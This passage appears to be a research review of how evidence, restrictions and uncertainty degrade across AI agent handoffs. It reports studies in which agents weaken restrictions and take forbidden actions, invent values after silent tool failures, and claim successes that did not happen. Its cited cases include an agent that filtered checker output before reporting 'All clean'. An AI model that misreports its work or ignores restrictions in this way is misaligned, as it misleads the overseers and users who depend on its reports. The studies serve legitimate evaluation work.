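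Summaries of summaries were worse than direct summaries of the same length, especially on a paper's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often. For example, one abstract reported that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the association reversed after adjustment for smoking and other factors. This qualification became harder to follow each time the summary was shortened, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the paper. Facts about who took part in a study survived comparatively well.

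Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found an exception when the previous summary was the best of its group. The next worker then often did as well from it as from the original, or better, presumably because a clear 500-character text is easier to understand than a technical abstract. Even so, the conclusion did not fully benefit. A system that offers the next agent both the summary and the record would keep the advantage of a good summary.

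Liu modelled his experiment on one from 2021 in which people played unfamiliar video games for two lives each and left a message for the next player. Those human chains, however, learned about as fast as individuals who could play as often as they liked. Differences between the games and Liu's worlds could explain this, since a human player could pass on a successful route and may have needed fewer lives to see a rule. Nobody has yet tested people on Liu's worlds.

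### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can pass on a fact without conveying what follows from it. In the main example of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the August 2026 study of restrictions, a reviewing agent finds that a summary for a vendor lacks the security approval it needs. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

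The study contains 1,296 such episodes, with six model configurations and invented office tasks. In all of them the reviewing agent had correctly identified the obstacle, and no new permission arrived afterwards, so any weakening must have happened in the handoff. The researchers compared a handoff that carried the restriction forward unchanged with others that summarised it or placed it in a new context. They counted how often the text weakened or lost the restriction, and how often the next agent then chose a forbidden action:

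| How the handoff treated the restriction | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it but kept the fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Put a deadline before it | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Described a consensus to proceed | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly called the risk low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
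| Left the approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These percentages do not estimate how often restrictions weaken in ordinary work. Several conditions deliberately add pressure, such as a deadline or an apparent consensus. The repeated summaries came from a model that simulated all the stages in one response, not from separate agents. The last agent had instructions to stop for an explicit obstacle but not for a mere caveat, so the wording of the handoff was decisive almost by design. An agent instructed to ask whenever it saw a caveat would have done better.

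Summaries can also weaken or lose restrictions without that pressure. In a separate comparison, an ordinary two-step summary that didn't mention a consensus to deliver weakened or lost every restriction and led to a forbidden action in 54.2% of cases. A light, one-step summary weakened 25% of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. The message format also differed between the two procedures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of summarising twice.

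Results also differed greatly between models. Across all the main conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in its reasoning mode, did so in 58.3% of episodes. But GPT-5.4-mini's handoffs also weakened or lost the restriction in 22.7% of episodes, which a check of its actions alone would have missed.

The repair experiments examined the damaged text separately from the behaviour that followed it. The researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two different agents, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored the full description of the restriction (the order to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a permitted alternative), the rate fell to zero, and the agents recognised the obstacle 99.2% of the time, up from 6.2%. A prompt telling the agents to check for visible authorisation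 worked nearly as well, reducing the rate of forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the prompt did not change the handoff, so a later agent without it would receive the same misleading text.

In a related comparison, adding only the "stop" label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. The same may be true of gaps in evidence, though nobody has tested it this way. "The list may be incomplete" states a condition the next agent can ignore, while "Do not report a rate until someone has retrieved the other 400 invoices" specifies how the gap limits that agent's work.

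### Whether sources and expressions of doubt survive

For an evidence chain, the most important things to measure are whether a claim keeps its source and whether it keeps its degree of certainty. Most of these experiments measured neither:

| Experiment | Survival of sources | Survival of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Not measured | Not measured |
| Liu | Not measured | Requested in some notes, but not counted |
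| *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* | One of five items in a combined score | Only whether a requirement became a caveat |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | Not measured | Not measured |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Not measured | Only as part of a paper's findings |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Quotations and speakers' names | Measured directly |

Zeng's JSON messages had fields for people, quantities and prohibitions, but none for where a fact came from or how sure anyone was of it. A chain of agents could therefore get his near-perfect scores while losing the source of every fact.

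In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, two of the 26 tracked details were hedges, including a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". Hedges had a half-life of one handoff, the shortest of any category, and quotations disappeared within about one to three handoffs. The city's name survived in every chain, and the officials' names survived in a quarter to half of them. A reader of the final version could still tell what the story was about, but had lost much of what would help them check it.

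The chains of 100 agents are much longer than those in working systems, but the result is also relevant to short chains because the hedges had a half-life of one handoff. The result comes from a single article and model, and it does not prove that doubtful claims were restated as certain. The tracked claims had the same half-life as the hedges, so some hedges may have disappeared along with the sentences they qualified.

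A second experiment in the same paper measured how certain a text sounded as agents passed it on. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 agents. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The tentative versions rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the confident ones fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

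This partly answers the question raised by the irrigation citations, whether agents turn hedged claims into flat ones more systematically than people do. The agents in this experiment made some claims more confident and others less, as the human authors had, but they moved them towards the same moderate level of confidence. The originally hedged texts ended with an average score of 4.29 and the originally assertive ones with 4.54, a difference too small for a reader to notice. When speculation and established fact are both stated with moderate confidence, readers can't use the tone to judge the evidence.

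Disagreement faded in a similar way. A text about data privacy set out three points of view, each introduced as a view that some people hold. After 100 handoffs, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%. The remaining text often read like a neutral framework. In follow-up tests, human readers remembered fewer facts from texts that had gone through the chains than from the originals, but rated the chain texts as more credible.

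*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested the obvious countermeasure of sending a claim's source and degree of support along with it. The experiment used claims that fact-checkers had been unable to confirm or refute from Wikipedia, and passed them through five agents running on small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it was given no means of verifying the claim. In one arrangement, the agent saw only the previous text. In the other, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them in separate fields.

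With text alone, 63% of the claims kept their meaning after five handoffs when all the agents used the same model, and 31% did when each used a different one. In the mixed chains, on average, 59% of the separate statements in the final text had no support in the original claim or the available evidence. With the extra fields, about 96% of the claims kept their meaning in both kinds of chain, and the share of unsupported statements fell to 2–3%.

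The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. An agent that must return a claim in a separate field may simply copy it, whatever the other fields contain. Cao and Dou did not test the fields one by one or include a version with a claim field but no source information. The experiment also stops before anyone uses the claims, so it cannot show whether a reader would notice the label "unsupported" and act on it.

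Checking only the last handoff would have missed many earlier failures to pass on source information. In the mixed chains, 99.93% of the final messages had complete information about source and support, but the check compared each message only with what that agent had received. At the fourth of the five stages, 35% of messages had failed the check because something was missing, altered or in an invalid format. So only about 64% of the chains can have been intact from beginning to end. For chains that used one model throughout, the published rates imply a figure between 52% and 84%.

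## Tests in which evidence is missing, false or invalid

Agents often copy planted errors as accurately as they copy facts, so readers learn of a fault in the evidence only if an agent notices and discloses it. Researchers test whether agents do both by, for example, removing a record or inserting an outdated figure, then comparing the agent's response with the evidence it received. Most of these tests involve a single agent, so they don't cover handoffs between agents, but they show how much warning the first agent in a chain is likely to give.

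### One agent with a faulty tool

The finding that agents fabricate mainly when a tool gives no sign of failure comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which an agent had to fetch an exact value, such as an account balance, from a fictional company system that never returned a usable one. When the response had an error status, the agent never invented a value or gave a false excuse under the main prompt. When the status was "ok", it often presented an unusable or invented value as the answer, or gave a false reason for withholding it:

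| What the tool returned with the status "ok" | Invented or unusable value, or false excuse |
|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | 3.5% |

The agent did worst when the retrieval returned something that looked like an answer. The 600 invoices in the earlier example are one of these dangerous cases because they look complete. Missing data or fields were also the most common fault in Singh and colleagues' audit of real tools. Yet the agent could recognise most of the failures when it had to. Adding one sentence that required it to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering cut the rate across all eight kinds of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%.

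The main model in that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is old, but *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar weakness in five other agents. All five received the same tool responses in 120 scenarios, and each did worst in the 40 where the data were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty and no error code indicated the problem. The best agent handled 29 of these 40 correctly and the weakest handled 13. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave a figure from the 2011 census as if it were current. The other two read the year beside the figure and returned the latest figure instead.

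An agent's report may hide a failure even when the agent can plainly see it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 requests, each followed by an obvious tool failure such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. Human annotators read the 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened.

Among the three models tested first, nearly all these false claims came from two of the five task types. One type forced a choice and had a rate of 85%, and the other pressured the agent to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero in neutral tasks, and urgency made little difference. The 22.8% average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each type the test contains.

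A general instruction to be transparent lowered the average to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%, and annotators also judged more of these responses useful. But every task contained a failure, so the test can't show whether the same fields would lead an agent to cast doubt on a tool that had worked.

### Checks that fail and analyses that continue

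Sometimes the warning that evidence is invalid comes from the agent's own calculation. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 tasks from industrial quality control to test how agents respond. Anyone investigating why a factory's parts vary in size must first check the measuring device. If the device accounts for more than 30% of the variation, for example, an analysis of the parts is invalid however well it is done. The agent has to run the check, read the result and decide whether to continue, stop or use another approach.

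Many decisions came in pairs, with data that passed the check in one version and failed it in the other, so an agent that always stopped would also score badly. On these decisions, 13 models acted correctly 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. The scoring counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent goes on to write in its report that nobody should use the result.

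Peng and colleagues therefore had three certified quality experts audit a sample of the reports blind. The sample covered 60 decisions by 11 of the agents, including 40 where the correct course was to stop or take another route. A report counted as acting on invalid evidence if it asserted a conclusion that the failed check ruled out, or recommended an action based on that conclusion. After weighting the sample to match all such decisions that the agents reached, the researchers estimated that reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of them (interval 31% to 61%).

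The strict scoring had marked 32 of those 40 decisions as wrong. In 17 of the 32, the report acted on invalid evidence. In the other 15, it withheld the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so nearly half of the apparent failures would not have misled a careful reader. The experts also found overclaiming in 30% of the 20 reports on decisions where the check had passed, so part of the 47% may reflect a general habit of claiming too much. All three experts agreed on whether a report asserted a forbidden conclusion in only 44 of the 60 cases. When three AI models answered the same questions, their rates for the 40 decisions ranged from 30% to 72%.

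One report gave an index of 0.60 for how well a process stayed within its limits and warned against treating the unstable data as a single process. Its summary later gave 0.60 as the process's long-term performance without the warning, so a manager who read only the summary would not have known about the problem. However, in an exploratory, machine-assisted review of the same sample, 11 reports that the experts had cleared repeated a figure from a later analysis in another section, and ten of them kept the figure's restrictions.

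In 272 decisions, the agent reported every value that the check needed, the scorer confirmed those values, and they showed that the agent should stop or take another route. The agent still took the wrong course in 201 of these decisions. In 174 of those 201, its log listed the failed check before the forbidden analysis. That order does not prove that the model read the warning first, because one script can calculate both results at once.

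Pressure to finish the task explains some of this. Under instructions that counted a justified stop as completion, GPT-6-astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where the right choice was to stop or take another route, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where the right choice was to continue. The other 12 models remained below 50% on decisions that called for stopping or taking another route.

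People also skip such checks. In a private collection of 155 real improvement projects, only 16 of 63 studies of measuring devices applied one of the benchmark's criteria. No people were tested on the benchmark's tasks, so the results don't show that agents are worse at these checks than the analysts they might replace.

### Acting without the decisive record

A report can at least mention a gap in its evidence, but the next person to see a refund or a changed record can't tell from it what evidence the agent had. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents had the necessary evidence before they took such actions. The researchers removed or altered evidence in tasks that called for a single action, and tested three models, each in agent software made for its model family.

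Making one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases lowered the share of runs in which the agent acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of runs. Changing a record in 22 of the cases so that it contradicted a condition for acting lowered the share by 55 to 70 points. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison is rough, but the agents seem to have treated evidence against an action as a stronger reason not to act than missing evidence for it.

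The agents had not simply forgotten to look. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that should have supplied it, though not necessarily before acting. Lin and colleagues then varied how the gap appeared to the agent:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted | GLM-5.2 acted | Qwen3.8-Flash acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
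| Record unavailable, and the agent received the relevant tool responses directly | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Record unavailable, and the requester said someone had checked it and found it satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Receiving the tool responses directly had a clear effect only on Qwen. The requester's assurance made all three agents much more cautious, perhaps because it drew attention to the one record they could not see. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of them.

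The problem appears more often while an agent is working than when it judges a finished case. In a related comparison, three agents judged whether a proposed action was justified, and at least 95% of their answers were right. When the same agents had to gather the evidence and act on it themselves, they completed at most 52% of the same cases correctly. The scoring covered the agents' actions, so it doesn't show how many would have admitted gaps in their evidence in a written report.

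### What reaches the orchestrator

In a team of agents, the one that encounters a fault often doesn't write the report. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared single agents that could search the web with teams in which an orchestrator had to send each question to a searching agent and received only its final answer. The questions were about simple facts, such as the year a book came out. When the facts were too recent for the models to know from training, single agents answered 75% of questions correctly and teams answered 64–66% correctly.

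The gap was wider on items where a website had refused access. Single agents answered 73% of these correctly, against 52–54% for the teams. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site. In one team's run, the orchestrator kept asking for the same blocked World Bank page because no searching agent had told it about the block. But instructing the searching agents to report such failures brought only limited gains, so lost error messages can't fully explain the gap.

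Orchestrators also changed questions when passing them on. When GPT-5 was asked about a 2026 book called *The Night We Met*, it told the searching agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The agent correctly answered 2015, so the error could be found only by comparing the two questions. In another run, the orchestrator described a 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film. The novel appeared three times in the searching agent's results, but the agent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted the guess. The study used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

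In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether orchestrators report their subagents' findings faithfully. They examined three open-source systems that write long research reports with citations, on 20 tasks each. An AI judge compared sampled sentences from each agent with everything that agent had received. For each sentence in the final report that its citations failed to support, the judge also worked backwards until it found an agent whose output departed from its inputs.

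| System | Final-report claims that their citations supported | Orchestrator sentences with a fault | Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 92.5% | 100% |

Most of the faults in AI-Q's orchestrator were missing citations, too few citations, or reliance on a note that had none. About 31% of its faults, or roughly one in ten of its sampled sentences, were statements that its inputs did not fully support. None of the faults in MS-Agent's orchestrator were of this kind, but most of those in TrajectoryKit's were. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

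The share of faults attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high. The tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first fault, so if an orchestrator drops a citation, the fault is attributed to it even when the subagent's note was also unsupported. Such notes were common. In AI-Q, 70.8% of the researching agent's sampled sentences had a fault, most often a statement that its own inputs did not support. Summaries of single documents were much more accurate. The judge matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 test sentences, so small differences in these figures mean little.

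Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the notes. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 tasks. The gain is not much larger than the standard errors of about four points, but it agrees with Liu's finding that a writing agent does better with the record than with another agent's summary of it.

### Teams whose members hold private documents

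Agents that work for different people or companies can't open each other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the software company Salesforce, covers more than 2,500 runs of teams of such agents in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents and negotiations. Each agent had its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

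The researchers assessed each run at three levels: the environment's log of what every agent did, the quality of the final product (such as a legal memo or a database entry), and each agent's conduct in its messages (including whether it made things up or revealed secrets). By comparing the levels, they could check a statement such as "I have no access" against what the agent had tried. They used these records to list 20 failure modes, several of which are breaks in an evidence chain.

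In one type of failure, labelled "confident false missing", an agent reports that evidence was not provided when another agent has it. In an antitrust case, a lead agent had to write a memo about an expert's market-share figures. The memo listed the expert's report as "Not reviewed because not provided", but another agent in the lead's directory had the report, and the lead had contacted nobody. The memo scored 0.75 out of 1. In a zoning case, an agent wrote that nobody had supplied the relevant ordinance, which the only other agent had, and scored 0.91. Both agents disclosed that evidence was missing but gave the wrong reason. A reader would conclude that the document was unobtainable, when the agent might have obtained it by sending one message.

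In "filing on unchecked corroboration", an agent treats another agent's account of the evidence as the evidence itself. In one run, a coordinator with web access had to find the result of a football match. Other agents sent it quotations from news sites, and it filed its answer without opening any of the sites, noting "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The quotations were genuine and the run got full marks. But in another run of the same kind, an analyst labelled model-generated text "Exact retrieved FIFA lines". When challenged, it admitted that the text was not a verbatim quotation and that the web address it had cited did not appear in the search response. A coordinator that opens no sources can't distinguish genuine quotations from generated text like this.

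False reports of failure spread just as easily. In one team, only one agent could reach the web. When its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, the agent told the others that it had no access and never tried another method, and the team scored zero.

"Lineage discontinuity", or lost lineage, means that nobody can connect a final record to the original permission, the delegation that followed and the event it describes. The study prints no example, but a contract negotiation comes close. One agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where it should have been. Anyone who later relied on the approval would have had only the agent's report as evidence.

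Across the whole collection, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a source again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. This result is hard to turn into a rate because the study doesn't say how often such a check was possible. An agent can't open a document that only another agent holds, though it can ask for a copy, but the football coordinator could have opened the news sites. The researchers also acknowledge that the software that did part of the tagging may have missed some failures. Agents did check each other's work when the procedure required it. In a software release, for example, one agent had to test another's file and rejected it until the numbers matched.

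Some agents noticed a contradiction and still filed the wrong answer. In a simulated cyberattack, an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised machine and told the lead agent that the lead had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change its decision. The analyst then entered the lead's choice in the isolated-machine field of its final record, even though it named the right machine in its written account and said there that nobody had confirmed the isolation. A program that read only the field would have missed the problem, which a person could have seen by reading the account.

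Most of this was not visible in the scores for the final product. In the legal scenarios, the score was the share of listed criteria that the document met, and a capable lead agent could meet many of them from its own files. Longer documents tended to score higher regardless of what the other agents had done. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores, whereas replacing the specialists raised them about as often as it lowered them.

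Some agents handled gaps well. One lead agent, which scored 0.98, stated in its filing which materials it had lacked and which colleagues had supplied them. The study gives few overall frequencies, and its conclusions are about which failures occur rather than how common they are.

Cemri and colleagues' 2025 study of agent teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace produced an earlier list of failures, MAST. It includes missing or incomplete verification, ignored input from other agents, and stopping too early. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their 20 failure modes with MAST and found no counterpart for seven, including "confident false missing" and "lost lineage". In their view, these seven arise only when agents have separate files or serve different people.

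### Honest error and deception

A false statement can come from ignorance, carelessness or an intention to mislead, and the text may be the same in each case. The names of the measures don't identify the cause. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* classes a response as dishonest if it misrepresents the value or the reason for its absence, even if the model only repeated garbled characters. Peng and colleagues use the term "action bias" for agents that continue after a failed check, but state that they make no claim about the cause.

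Logs can narrow the possible explanations. In the antitrust case, the log shows that the lead never asked who had the expert's report, so it had no evidence for saying "not provided", but nothing shows that it knew the claim was false. Some other agents in the Salesforce-led study misled people because they had private instructions to do so. A merchant's agent insisted that only two tents were available when it had 40 in stock. The buyer's agent pointed out that this conflicted with the merchant's own shipping notice, got no explanation, and gave up the purchase. Such a scenario tests whether the other side can detect deception, but provides no evidence that agents deceive without instructions.

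The test by Zhu and colleagues falls between these cases. The model was shown the failure, so ignorance can't explain a claim of success. False claims were concentrated in tasks with pressure to give an answer or to conceal, which looks more like compliance with the user than the agent's own plan. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of pressure, so they could not isolate its effect. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the evidence fixed, vary only what the agent could gain from a false report, and count the false reports.

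A mandatory field for missing evidence can help an agent that overlooks a gap, but an agent that intends to mislead can fill in the field falsely. Detecting a false entry requires a record that the agent did not write.

### From planted faults to ordinary work

How often a report hides a break depends on how often the evidence is faulty and how often the agent then fails to say so. Tests with planted faults measure only how often the agent fails to say so, and only for the faults that the experimenters chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of tool responses are silently incomplete and that the agent fails to say so in a fifth of those cases. Then 0.4% of responses cause a hidden break. If a report draws on 50 responses and the faults are independent, the chance that it contains at least one hidden break is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. A figure such as 45.3% or 47% can't be converted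 into the share of ordinary reports that hide a break without knowing how often the evidence is faulty.

Constructed scenarios also remove many of the ways a fault might be noticed. A real user may know roughly what the answer should be, ask a follow-up question or try out the result. But real tasks are longer and messier than most tests, and nobody has marked the fault in advance.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in real conversations, and compared each report with the agent's earlier messages and tool outputs. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. One author made the initial judgements and another verified them, so the exact figure is less certain than it would be if two people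 had judged the reports independently.

The study also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested an older version. In another, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, which removed any error messages before the agent read the result. It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

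Agents had usually done real work in such cases, and the false claim often appeared alongside genuine edits and passing tests. One agent passed 225 tests, sent the changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Most of these cases look like overconfident inference, though an agent's intent can't be established from a conversation log. The collection includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so it probably underrepresents the best-hidden ones. It also covers only coding work, where a developer can often check a claim by running the code. A manager who receives a market analysis or an overdue rate seldom has such a quick way to check it.

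## Audits, incidents and working deployments

Singh and colleagues looked for real tools that return incomplete data without warning in ToolUniverse, an open collection of scientific databases and programs for AI agents. Tests with planted faults cannot show how often this happens. A typical database in the collection has a website for people and a programming interface (API) for software. ToolUniverse adds a wrapper, a small program that turns an agent's request into an API call and passes back the answer. Information can go missing in the database, the API or the wrapper before it reaches the agent.

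### Silent failures in scientific tools

The audit, from September 2026, began with 63 randomly chosen databases and programs. An AI agent read their manuals, release notes and bug reports, and listed points where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. For each suspected fault, another agent received a research question that would expose the fault if it existed, with no hint that anything might be wrong. If the first question exposed it, four more followed, with different inputs where possible. Two of the researchers then rechecked 198 test cases on 15 of the databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

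Among these failures, missing data or fields came up 38 times, and problems with searching, filtering or ranking came up 20 times. 52 failures originated in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so the loss usually happened before the data reached the agent. In such cases even a complete log of the agent's inputs may look in order, so an auditor would have to compare it with the database's own website.

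When searching the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, the agent treated a capped result as complete. The archive has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000, less than 2% of them. With ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, the agent received a score intact but mistook it for a raw count. The database defines the score as −10 log₁₀ q, where a small q means that the result is unlikely to be a false positive, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰.

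Sometimes the agent caused the gap itself. When asked for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations" (breaches of a US reporting law), it searched for the whole phrase instead of "FDAAA 801" and got an empty list. Someone who saw only the empty list could conclude that there were no such trials.

The test cases behind the 46% figure (91 of 198) came from a deliberate search for faults, so it is not the failure rate of scientific tools, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. The paper also describes the 15 databases as chosen at random in one passage and for their documented faults in another. As in the planted-fault tests, the agent generally reported open failures, such as refused access, but often failed to mention possible truncation. The agent ran on a small, cheap model, but a stronger one would not have received the missing fields either.

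### Citations in AI research products

Many AI products now answer questions with long reports full of links. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated checking whether the linked pages support the text. The researchers put 303 questions to nine public search and research products, split the answers into statements, and had an AI judge decide which of the listed sources supported each statement.

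The results form two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In grid C, a 1 means that the statement cites the source. In grid S, a 1 means that the source supports the statement. Two of the paper's eight measures compare the grids:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The grids also distinguish two faults that look the same to a reader: a statement that cites the wrong source when another listed source supports it, and a statement that no listed source supports, whose row in S is empty. A reviewer can fix the first by correcting the citation.

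On 27 August 2025, the share of relevant statements with no support in the listed sources ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Citation accuracy in the products' research modes ranged from about 50% to 79%, although the paper gives Gemini's as 40.3% in its text and 50.3% in its table. The companies have since replaced the models, so these scores don't describe the current ones. The scores were also approximate, because the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones and about 15% of the web addresses could not be read.

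Newer audits find that most cited works exist, but that many do not support the claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly products from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, which suggests that the model made them up. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed. The two research agents differed widely, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so long research doesn't seem to make invented addresses unavoidable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

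Checking that a reference's link works does not show whether the page supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 references from agents working on open biomedical questions. About 35 (0.7%) were invented, a particular problem with one model's clinical-trial numbers, but 15.9% of the real references did not support the claims they were cited for. *BizSage* (2026) is a comparison by the developers of one of the systems tested. It found that a rival system produced only five invented references in twenty literature surveys, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields.

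Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The links and topics stayed good, but support for the claims fell:

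| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their scoring method may account for some of it. The software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the AI judge compares each sentence with one source at a time. A sentence that combines facts from two sources can therefore fail both comparisons. If longer searches lead a model to combine more sources, its score would fall even if its accuracy did not. Both models also have successors.

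An audit's result depends heavily on whether it starts from the citations or the claims. When Hirsch and colleagues ran the research system AI-Q on 50 questions, 87.6% of its citations passed their check, but only 64.5% of the claims that needed a citation had adequate support. A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore get a better impression of the report than one who picks a few claims and looks for their evidence. Overall quality scores are no substitute for either kind of audit. TrajectoryKit's citations rarely supported its claims, yet it ranked third among open-source systems on a leading benchmark in May 2026, with a quality score close to MS-Agent's. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to another agent's internal notes instead of a source document, so readers could not open them.

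These audits don't measure how many claims are false, since a claim without a good citation can still be true. They also don't cover what a report tells the reader about the agents' own work, which can be wrong even when every reference is correct. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The plan was to test a method with several values of one setting. After revisions, the code effectively tested only one value, but the paper still described the broader test.

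### Breaks in working systems

Developers' own accounts of failures are less systematic than audits, but they often show how a break arose. DREAMS is a system of agents that runs simulations of materials. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, an undated project page, lists five kinds of fabrication that kept recurring in an early version. The agents:

- wrote final results that came from no calculation
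- invented inputs for later steps
- worked out numbers themselves instead of using a tool
- reported success when a tool had reported failure
- reused old results that were no longer valid

Checking only the last calculation could miss two of these problems. If an invented input goes into a real simulation, the output still has a real log, and an outdated result still has a real source. The page gives no counts, so it is unclear which problem was most common. The developers are now building safeguards that link each reported number to a stored tool result.

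Data can also be lost before any calculation starts. In *FedReady*, Xu, Roth and colleagues (2026) used agents to prepare for federated learning, in which institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. The agents had to identify sites with suitable data. One site, simulated with public data, had 4,217 eye images sorted into folders named "glaucoma" and "normal", as the task required. But the parent folder's name began with "seg", so a program labelled the images as data for segmentation, the task of outlining parts of an image, and left the diagnostic folders out of the site's description. An agent read that description and reasonably replied that the site was not applicable. The run appeared to succeed, but it left out the 4,217 images.

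As in the invoice example, every later step was sensible given its input. The team recovered all the images after correcting the program. In two other incidents, code written by agents imposed requirements that were not in the task and discarded 1,949 valid records. The system also made the opposite mistake when it labelled a completed training run as failed because the log contained an error message, and started an unnecessary rerun.

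Xu and colleagues found these incidents by searching 254,854 files left over from development. They analysed 19, including an incident only if the files showed how it had happened. They attribute 15 mainly to a component making a decision without the necessary evidence or authority, or to information that changed between approval and use. The other four were faults that appeared only when the software ran. One team classified all the incidents, with no independent check. The team also could not reconstruct how many runs or attempts there had been, so the 19 incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

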